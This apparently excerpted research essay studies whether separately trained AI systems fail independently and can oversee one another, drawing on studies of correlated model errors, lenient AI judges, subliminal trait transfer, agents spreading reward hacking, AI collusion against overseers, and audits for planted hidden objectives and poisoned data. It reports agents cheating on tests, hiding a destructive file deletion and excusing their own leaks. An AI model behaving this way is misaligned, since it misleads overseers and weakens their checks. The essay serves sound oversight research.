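Real teams probably never reach the last row. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, which the reviewers call rather contrived, and a positive one in Knight and Leveson's data. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Their more modest claim, that different methods will nearly always make some difference to what a team finds hard, is easier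 to accept. It implies that for teams of equal quality the joint failure rate should fall below Eckhardt and Lee's figure, even if it stays above the rate for independent failures.

Equal quality is an important condition. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second method may be very different but so unreliable that the project would do better to use the good method twice. In the example, though, B would have to miss about 46 per cent of flaws to be the worse choice, if its misses were unrelated to which flaws A found hard. If B missed 40 per cent, the two teams would jointly miss 1.6 per cent, still less than the 1.8 per cent for two teams with A's standard and habits. This favours a cheap second effort, such as a smaller model trained from scratch or an auditor with an unfamiliar method, provided that its blind spots are unrelated to the first team's.

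### One cause, two failures

Sometimes two teams both fail for a reason that has little to do with how hard the task is, such as using the same corrupted file or having the same administrator alter both runs. Reliability engineers call these common cause failures, which Rausand and Lundteigen define in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* as multiple failures due to a shared cause. The nuclear industry led the study of them because one such cause can disable both a safety system and its backup.

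A simple formula treats a fixed fraction b of each team's failures as coming from causes that hit both teams. If each fails with probability p, the shared causes produce a joint failure with probability bp. The rest of the failures, (1 − b)p for each team, coincide only by chance. Altogether the joint rate is about

bp + ((1 − b)p)².

With p at 5 per cent and b at 10 per cent, this comes to 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 per cent, against 0.25 per cent if every failure were independent. A shared fraction of one tenth therefore nearly triples the risk. A third team would reduce the joint rate only to 0.51 per cent, and adding more teams could never bring it below bp, which is 0.50 per cent. Getting below that limit requires removing some of the shared causes or making them rarer.

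The two kinds of model can give the same miss rate for two teams but different rates for three. With b at about 45 per cent, the common-cause formula reproduces the joint miss rate of 1.8 per cent from the earlier example. Under that formula a third team would hardly help, while under Eckhardt and Lee's model it cuts the rate to 1.1 per cent. The right model depends on whether the teams share a poisoned dataset, which every additional team would also use, or only a tendency to overlook the same things, which a lucky or talented team might escape. A project considering paying for a third team would therefore need to know why the first two failed together, as well as how often.

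The formula's weakness is that it reduces all the shared data, tools and people to one number, b. Nuclear engineers can estimate b from decades of recorded failures, but an AI project has no such record and would mostly be guessing. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, avoids the fixed fraction by treating shared hardware failures in the same way as shared programming mistakes, as the result of some operating conditions being harder on every component than others.

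### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

AI coding agents have made it easy to write dozens of versions of a program, and two studies from 2026 used them to test again whether versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five agent systems running 23 different models, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

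Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can often contain them. The mistake appeared in programs from different vendors and in different languages. Among pairs of failing programs written by different agent systems, 55 per cent (87 of 158) failed on exactly the same inputs. The figure for pairs from the same system was 65 per cent (34 of 52), so changing vendor made identical failures only a little less common.

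Ron and colleagues are still enthusiastic about voting, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because more than half of all the failures came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs can outvote one bad one. About a third of the groups still failed, on roughly 416 inputs each, close to the 419 on which the worst of them failed. Voting removed isolated errors but left the shared one almost untouched. The shared error is the greater concern for an AI project, since people are fairly likely to notice a model that is much worse than all the others.

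Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a far larger set of 224 programming tasks, with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the expected improvement and groups of five 44 per cent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent. The choice of model made the most difference, language made a little, and asking the model to be unconventional made almost none. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

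However, the study also found that groups of five programs from a single model were fully correct 94 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for mixed groups. This is probably because the stronger models had more programs left after an initial screening and so supplied more of the single-model groups. If so, this is the trade-off that Littlewood and colleagues described: the mixed groups gained more from voting but started with weaker programs.

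Many of these models were small or already dated. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but not necessarily more varied ones. In the study by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the failures that did occur were still heavily shared. Both studies also concern short programs with one right answer, whereas much of the work of training an AI system has no answer key.

### When an adversary picks the case

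All these models assume that cases arrive at random. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs come one after another from a fixed distribution. This fits radar echoes and honest mistakes reasonably well, but not an insider or a foreign agency that wants to hide something in a model. Such an adversary looks for and uses the kind of flaw that both teams are bad at finding.

When an adversary chooses the flaw, the relevant figure is how often both teams miss the flaw most likely to get past them, rather than the average over all flaws. In the earlier example, where the teams have the same hard cases, 1.8 per cent of all flaws get past both teams, but a hard flaw does so 36 per cent of the time, and the adversary will choose a hard one. If the teams have different hard cases, the adversary's best choice gets past one team 60 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, so it gets past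 both 0.6 per cent of the time. Having different hard cases therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 26 when flaws arise by chance, and by a factor of 60 when they are chosen by an adversary who knows the teams well.

An adversary can also create a common cause instead of looking for one, for example by tampering with an AI assistant that both teams use. The adversary then doesn't need to know what either team finds difficult. The shared fraction b could be close to 1 for a flaw planted this way, even if it is low for ordinary mistakes. We can therefore learn very little about sabotage from an estimate of b based on a project's record of accidents.

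### Making the teams different on purpose

Given their result, Knight and Leveson pointed to hardware design as an example to follow. Hardware designers work out how two devices could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than building them separately and hoping that chance will make them different. Littlewood and colleagues similarly advise choosing two methods that are equally good on average but strong on different kinds of case, though they admit that managers seldom know enough about their methods to do this well.

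Separating the teams can also make it harder to catch a mistake in the specification they share. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against multiple versions of the software for its 777 airliner because keeping the versions apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against a faulty specification. In an AI project, the specification describes how the model should behave. If two teams work from the same mistaken description and can't question the people who wrote it, both may reproduce the mistake.

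A project also can't assume that its efforts to make the two teams different have worked. The formulas give averages over all the teams it might have hired, and the two it did hire may overlap more than average. Among Knight and Leveson's versions, some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. The project could test its teams directly by planting known flaws and counting how many get past both. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues use for safety systems, it would need about 4,600 flaws without a joint miss to be 99 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 get past both teams. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. A smaller test might still expose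 a large overlap between an AI project's teams, even if it could never rule out a small one.

The same reasoning applies to auditors. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* extends the difficulty function from programmers to techniques for finding faults in programs. How much a technique adds depends on how well it finds the faults that the others miss. Five ways of questioning failed in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, and a sixth would probably have added much less than a first look at the training data.

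## Do separately trained AI systems fail differently, and would they report each other?

When a project has team B's model check team A's, the check works only if B's model both recognises the mistakes of A's model and reports them. B's model is unlikely to recognise mistakes it would make itself. Researchers have measured shared mistakes across hundreds of models, but have only recently begun to study what AI agents do when they see one another cheat.

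### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. The measure suits a project that compares two models' work, because models that give the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other, whereas different answers show that at least one is wrong.

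Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that both got a question wrong would give the same answer a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would presumably fall for many of the same ones. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

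On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. But a typical pair that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time, roughly two thirds of the way from chance to the rate for a pair that shared both. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their joint errors, whereas having the same maker added only 2.

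Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if they have nothing in common. The measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

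A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. If each question had ten options and the two 90 per cent models agreed on 87 per cent of the questions, their score would be about 0.31. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives each option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may add to the similarity. Goel and colleagues also suspect that switching from the transformer to another architecture, such as Mamba, may not restore much variety.

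Part of the trend could be an artefact. Strong models answer the easy questions correctly, so most of their remaining errors are on hard questions or on questions where the answer key is wrong. Two models that both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key count as sharing a mistake. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a set of rough numerical estimation problems. It flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those problems changed the models' average shared error by about 5 per cent.

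*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much a panel of AI judges loses through this overlap. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, or 5.1 per cent of the total, when independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation r among k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

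independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand such judges would be worth less than 2.6.

Forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people answered different questions from the models, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the gap is large. By the same formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

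### How much does a different maker help?

A project might hope to avoid this by taking its checker from another family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested that idea on 15 models from five families, all with downloadable weights. They gave pairs of models the same factual claims and counted false agreement, where both accept a false claim. They took each model's verdict both from its written answer and from a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a claim as true.

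With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

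The probability that two models both fail depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. Suppose that two related models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and that their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the covariance formula for joint failure, 9.8 per cent of false claims get past both models. If the project replaces one with an equally accurate model from another family, and the correlation falls to 0.26, 8.2 per cent get past both. If it keeps the related pair but improves each model until it accepts only 15 per cent of false claims, 6.8 per cent get past both. A project that has absorbed its rivals should therefore be wary of using an old rival's model as a checker just because it is different. After a year or two without updates, the model's lower accuracy could easily cancel out the benefit of less correlated errors.

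The evidence on whether models from the same family share more errors is also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues found that they do, while *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference among 15 small models. Across all pairs of those 15 models, estimation errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme items. On one set of questions, averaging all 15 models' estimates did not reduce their bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold.

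Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. A project can give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error.

This check finds only errors that produce a contradiction. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true claim. The check finds those 6. It misses the other 4, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks exactly like a correct verdict. A model that has learned to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, so the check is least useful for the models a project would most like to use. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal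 activity. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of claim and about 65 per cent of the time on unfamiliar kinds, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Lenient judges

Shared errors can make an AI judge lenient even if it has no intention of favouring a related model. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each of several companies and used its answers to mark other models. The judges gave too much credit to weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had given the same one. They gave too little credit to stronger models because they sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. A monitor weaker than the model it watches would probably miss the faults they share and raise false alarms about work it couldn't follow.

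Goel and colleagues found the same leniency with nine judges and 39 models. One judge, a Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model did better, with 51 per cent correct against the smaller Qwen model's 41. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

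Models are more lenient still towards work they have just done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, which rated code and other actions for quality or risk either in a fresh conversation or immediately after taking them. In a fresh conversation, the models rated working code above broken code 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when a model wrote the code and rated it in the same reply. In one setting, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code in which it had followed malicious instructions planted by the researchers. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

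The bias appeared when the action was in the model's own earlier part of the conversation, and it was much weaker when another model or a person had actually produced the action. Only telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias. More time to reason didn't reliably help. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions can therefore overestimate how well it will monitor its own.

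A second team's model would avoid most of this bias, but so would a fresh copy of the first team's model if the work were presented as somebody else's. To justify the cost of separate training, a second model has to catch more than a fresh copy would.

### What a shared base model carries over

If two teams post-train the same base model to save compute, the finished models may still be very similar. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models gave the same answer to 97 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong. One handles only text, and Meta seems to have built the other from it by adding the ability to read images. This is probably an extreme case, because learning to read images needn't change how a model answers text questions, whereas two post-training teams would both be trying to change the model's behaviour.

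Teams that share a base model may also pass traits to each other later through synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies made up entirely of properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then chose cats much more often than before. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model or closely matched ones. The numbers probably carry faint statistical traces of the teacher that affect only a model with similar weights.

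*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile, at least in small models with downloadable weights. LoRA is a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The trait passed best when the extra set was medium-sized. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues retrained all the weights.

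The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model that had picked up a preference for wolves from numbers generated by its teacher named wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as during fine-tuning. Without those instructions, it named them in 13 per cent, not far above the 9 per cent for an untreated model.

If large developers retrain all of a model's weights, traits may not spread between their models in this way. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and Nief and colleagues couldn't examine how that service works. Because the effect depends on the prompt, a trait that is strong in normal use may also hardly appear in an audit that uses different standing instructions from those in the training data.

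Parallel teams that exchange synthetic data should therefore check the source of the data as carefully as its content. If the teams share a base model, filtering the data may not stop a trait from passing between their models. If they pre-trained separately, traits probably can't spread this way, although the data can still carry over ordinary errors and opinions. The teams could reduce the risk by exchanging only tasks and having each model write its own answers. Data written by a shared AI research assistant carries a similar risk.

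The teams will often want to exchange answers as well. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gains more from a weaker model's answers when the two make different mistakes. Sharing data may therefore be most useful to the teams whose models differ most, which is also where it could reduce variety the most.

### Two Gemini models from one developer

The error studies mostly cover facts, forecasts and judgements about text, which models learn largely in pre-training from overlapping data. How often a model cheats depends more on the rewards its own team used in post-training, so models from separate teams might differ more in how often they cheat than in what they get wrong.

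The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported it.

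One developer can evidently produce models that behave very differently, but these two models are a poor test of the effect of separate teams. They are from different generations, so whoever trained Neon could learn from Flash's faults and use newer methods. Google also builds its Flash models to be fast and cheap, and smaller models may cheat partly because they are less able to do the task honestly. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, is a closer comparison because it is from the same generation as Neon, though these two may also differ in size and purpose.

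Other results in the tracker suggest that a developer's models tend to resemble one another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8 and 1.1 per cent of runs, and Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company's shared methods may improve or worsen every model it makes.

Even if two models were perfectly matched, a difference in their cheating rates wouldn't show that they fail independently, because they could still cheat in the same situations. Both models would cheat in about 5 per cent of cases if Neon's cheating were unrelated to Flash's, and in 8 per cent if Neon cheated only where Flash did. Researchers would have to compare the two models scenario by scenario to tell which is true.

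A cleaner experiment would train many pairs of small models with the same computing power, at the same time and to the same specification, varying only how separately the two models in each pair were made.

| How each pair is made | What the researchers would learn |
|---|---|
| One team trains twice from different random starting weights | How much two models differ by luck |
| Two teams post-train the same base model | What separate post-training adds |
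| Two teams in one organisation pre-train separately on the same raw data | What separate pre-training adds |
| Two companies train one model each | What a single project can't easily reproduce |

The researchers would put every model through the same scenarios and record how often both models in a pair fail in the same one. They would need many pairs of each kind, because any two teams might happen to be unusually alike. They should also have each model monitor its partner, because a model that cheats in some situation may still recognise cheating by another model.

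### Would AI systems unite against their overseers?

A model might also recognise another's fault and conceal it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that this kind of collusion needs favourable conditions, which developers can remove. Collusion is easier when few systems have to take part, they have similar histories and goals, and any two can communicate. It is also easier when the same systems deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others did, because they can then return favours and punish informers.

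Drexler recommends using many different systems, some to propose plans and others to look for flaws in them. Developers would limit the channels between systems and tell each one only what it needs for its task. They would also keep the models fixed and give them no memory of earlier problems. The systems would then have to collude successfully without practice, and any one critic could expose them. Drexler thinks developers have good reason to build systems this way even if collusion weren't a concern, since competing proposals and varied critics also give better answers.

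Having more potential informers makes a large difference if they act independently. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a plot. The chance that none reports it is 81 per cent with two systems and about 12 per cent with 20. But 20 copies of one model with the same information will probably all report the plot or all keep quiet, so shared origins weaken this protection just as they weaken protection against honest errors.

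Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, reject the idea of using AIs to check each other in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They compare it to a city of feuding sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. The children can pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems capable enough to matter would probably collude in the same way.

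Yudkowsky and Soares also see a dilemma in choosing the monitor, which has to be clever enough to understand every trick of the system it watches but not so clever that it might betray its overseers. They expect the temptation to collude to be greatest when people use AI systems to solve the alignment problem, because success would take away misaligned systems' last chance of gaining control, and no reward for informing could make up for that loss. They add that people who caught a system cheating still might not know how to fix it.

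Much of this disagreement comes from picturing different systems. Drexler mainly discusses systems that answer separate questions. Yudkowsky and Soares picture systems with lasting goals, which value control of the future above anything people could offer. Such systems could cooperate without wanting the same things, because two systems with unrelated aims might both prefer half of the world's resources to continued human control. But each would have to trust the other to share the resources afterwards. A system that expected betrayal might do better to report the plot, provided people could confirm the report and keep their promise of a reward.

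A single project will probably have most of the conditions that Drexler warns about unless it deliberately removes them. It may run thousands of copies of one or two models on long tasks, in a shared code repository where each copy can read the others' work. Agents get more done when they can build on one another's work, so keeping them apart would slow the project somewhat.

### What agents do when a teammate cheats

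*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how current agents respond to a teammate's misconduct. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit a correct program that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

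Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

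These agents imitated one another, but they had no common plan and no goal that set them against their overseers. A message from the cheater recommending the trick made no difference. The experiments can't show whether far more capable systems would form the kind of alliance that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but they show that agents which mostly behave well alone can cheat in a group without planning it together. A project that judged its agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often a team of them would cheat.

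The results also support part of Drexler's argument. Most of the experiments, including the networks, used copies of a single OpenAI model that could see one another's work. Drexler expects both conditions to help collusion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

This is encouraging for mixed teams, but Claude reported a faulty test rather than a dishonest teammate, and the instructions had invited it to do so. Vaid also never put Claude and OpenAI agents in the same network, where one might have influenced the other. A project also can't rely on a model just because of who developed it. Vaid cites experiments by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

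An agent's role mattered as well as its origin. In one experiment, Vaid had a copy of the OpenAI model review other copies' submissions. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though the same model readily copied cheats when working as a programmer. This suggests that copies of a single model can usefully check each other for plain rule-breaking, but are much less useful for catching faults that the reviewer shares.

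The reviewer's verdicts didn't stop the cheating from spreading. 59 of 172 agents copied the cheat after seeing it in the record, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. They had learned from the record how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better. For an AI project, this would mean keeping the full evidence where auditors can read it but the other agents can't.

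Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record already showed it as accepted. In a separate experiment where the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Announcing that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance only reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

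The habit of cheating faded when agents started afresh. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. After an incident, a project might do better to restart its agents with a clean record than to tell them the cheating was wrong. This wouldn't help if the cheats had already entered the training data for the next model.

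Agents have also copied one another's misconduct outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The Foundation had no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been the least likely to object.

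Vaid cites another case, from a study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which some agents did report a cheat to the other agents but had no way to stop it. A project that wants its AI systems to report each other has to let them directly contact people who can halt the work, and those people have to act before the project accepts the result.

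## Can an internal audit find what the training team missed or hid?

When a monitor raises an alarm, or one AI agent reports another, the audit team in a divided project has to find out what is wrong with the model. The team also has to look for faults that have set off no alarm. Nobody can count the faults that auditors have overlooked in a real model, so researchers plant a fault in a model and count how often auditors find it.

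### Looking for a planted fault

The closest thing to a direct test of separated teams is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Red teams trained models to have a hidden objective, and blue teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, auditors could recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. Asking the model directly never worked when auditors had only the access they could realistically expect.

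This is good news for internal auditors, who can look inside the model, but the task may have been too easy. The hidden objective came from fake documents about made-up biases in the system that scores a model's answers during training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the resulting behaviour was broad, common, unexpected and easy to trigger. It was therefore not surprised that auditors caught the behaviour, especially if they could read the training data. METR thinks the experiment reveals little about whether a company would catch a rarer or more sophisticated fault.

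The experiment's red teams were also cooperative and had no stake in the audit failing, whereas a training team in a real project might withhold data or press for an early release. The model was older than today's models and probably worse at recognising an audit.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the planted faults more varied and harder to find. They gave each of 56 versions of an open Llama model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained every model not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard because a real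 audit team would have to follow up all ten.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. With this tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 per cent of investigations on models trained from documents, which implies only about 31 per cent on models trained from example conversations. An insider who wanted to hide something would presumably train the model from example conversations.

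Tools for examining the model's internals were less useful than the experiment by Marks and colleagues might suggest. They raised the agent's success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models and made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22 per cent. Some tools produced good clues that the agent failed to use, because it used the tools too rarely, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. Giving auditors access to a model's internals therefore won't help much unless they know how to interpret what they find.

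Different methods also missed different faults. When the agent could read the results of Petri, an automated tool that stages test scenarios, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 31 per cent. But it recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without Petri. It recognised a planted concern with animal welfare less often with Petri, in 37 investigations compared with 60 without it. An audit team that used only the method with the better average would miss some faults that the other finds.

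### What the auditor knows

Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditors knew instead of which tools they had. Auditors who knew only what kind of situation triggered the model's secret loyalty to a politician still found nothing, but those who knew the politician's name did better.

| What the auditor had | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| Conversation with a model that has some planted behaviour (Sheshadri and colleagues) | The behaviour, in 35.5% of investigations |
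| The same, plus a tool that tries many varied prompts | The behaviour, in 52 to 58% of investigations |
| Questioning a model that may have a secret loyalty (Lamerton and Roger) | Nothing |
| The same, plus the situation that triggers the loyalty | Nothing |
| The same, but with the politician's name instead of the trigger | Signs of the loyalty in 0 to 17% of answers, depending on model and technique |
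| 100 training examples, of which about 12 were poisoned | 7 examples with the top suspicion score, 5 of them poisoned |
| 100 training examples, of which about 3 were poisoned | 3 examples with the top suspicion score, 1 of them poisoned |

A rate of 17 per cent per answer is still useful, because an auditor needs only one good lead. When asked directly about the politician by name, all three main models gave revealing answers, in 3 to 5 of 30 attempts. A tip about who benefits can therefore make a hopeless search feasible. But when benign data made up most of the training set, as it would in practice, no technique produced more than one revealing answer in 30.

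Without a tip, auditors could test a list of possible combinations of beneficiary and trigger. Lamerton and Roger consider a full search prohibitively expensive. A frontier project with tens of thousands of agents could probably test a long list, but it would find the loyalty only if the list included the right combination. Testing could also raise false alarms. When an automated auditor had both the name and the trigger, even a small model with no planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of runs. Auditors therefore need an untouched model for comparison, and a project's records should include one from before the suspected tampering.

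Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model, but it may not scale easily. In each of three samples of 100 examples, the AI monitor gave its top suspicion score to two innocent conversations, roughly 2 per cent of the innocent ones. Suppose a million examples include 100 poisoned ones. A random sample of 100 would contain no poisoned examples 99 per cent of the time. If the monitor read all million, at that rate it would flag about 20,000 innocent examples along with at most 100 poisoned ones. The auditors would then need a slower, more careful second stage to separate them.

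### Reviews of real models

Auditors of a real model have no complete list of its flaws to check their findings against, so the best available evidence is what one reviewer noticed and another didn't. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or developers in a way that contributed to a catastrophe, and judged this risk very low but not negligible. The company then had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR review the argument. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* says the internal team had all the information that the assessment's writers had. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says both groups agreed with the risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

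METR's most useful contribution came from a routine request that Anthropic confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't directly punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such punishment matters because monitors read that reasoning, and a model can learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its assessment. The internal team had drafted a review by about this time, so it may already have missed the mistake. It seems to have been an honest mistake, the kind people make about their own work when nobody asks them to check.

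Bowman and colleagues report that the reviews led Anthropic to change its training so that the model's reasoning would be easier to monitor. The problem came back, however. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists considerable grading pressure on written reasoning among the lapses in the company's August 2026 assessment, along with training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unrestricted agents working unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. An outsider who could only talk to the finished model would have had almost no chance of discovering any of these, whereas insiders know where the records are. Outsiders are still more likely to question what insiders take for granted.

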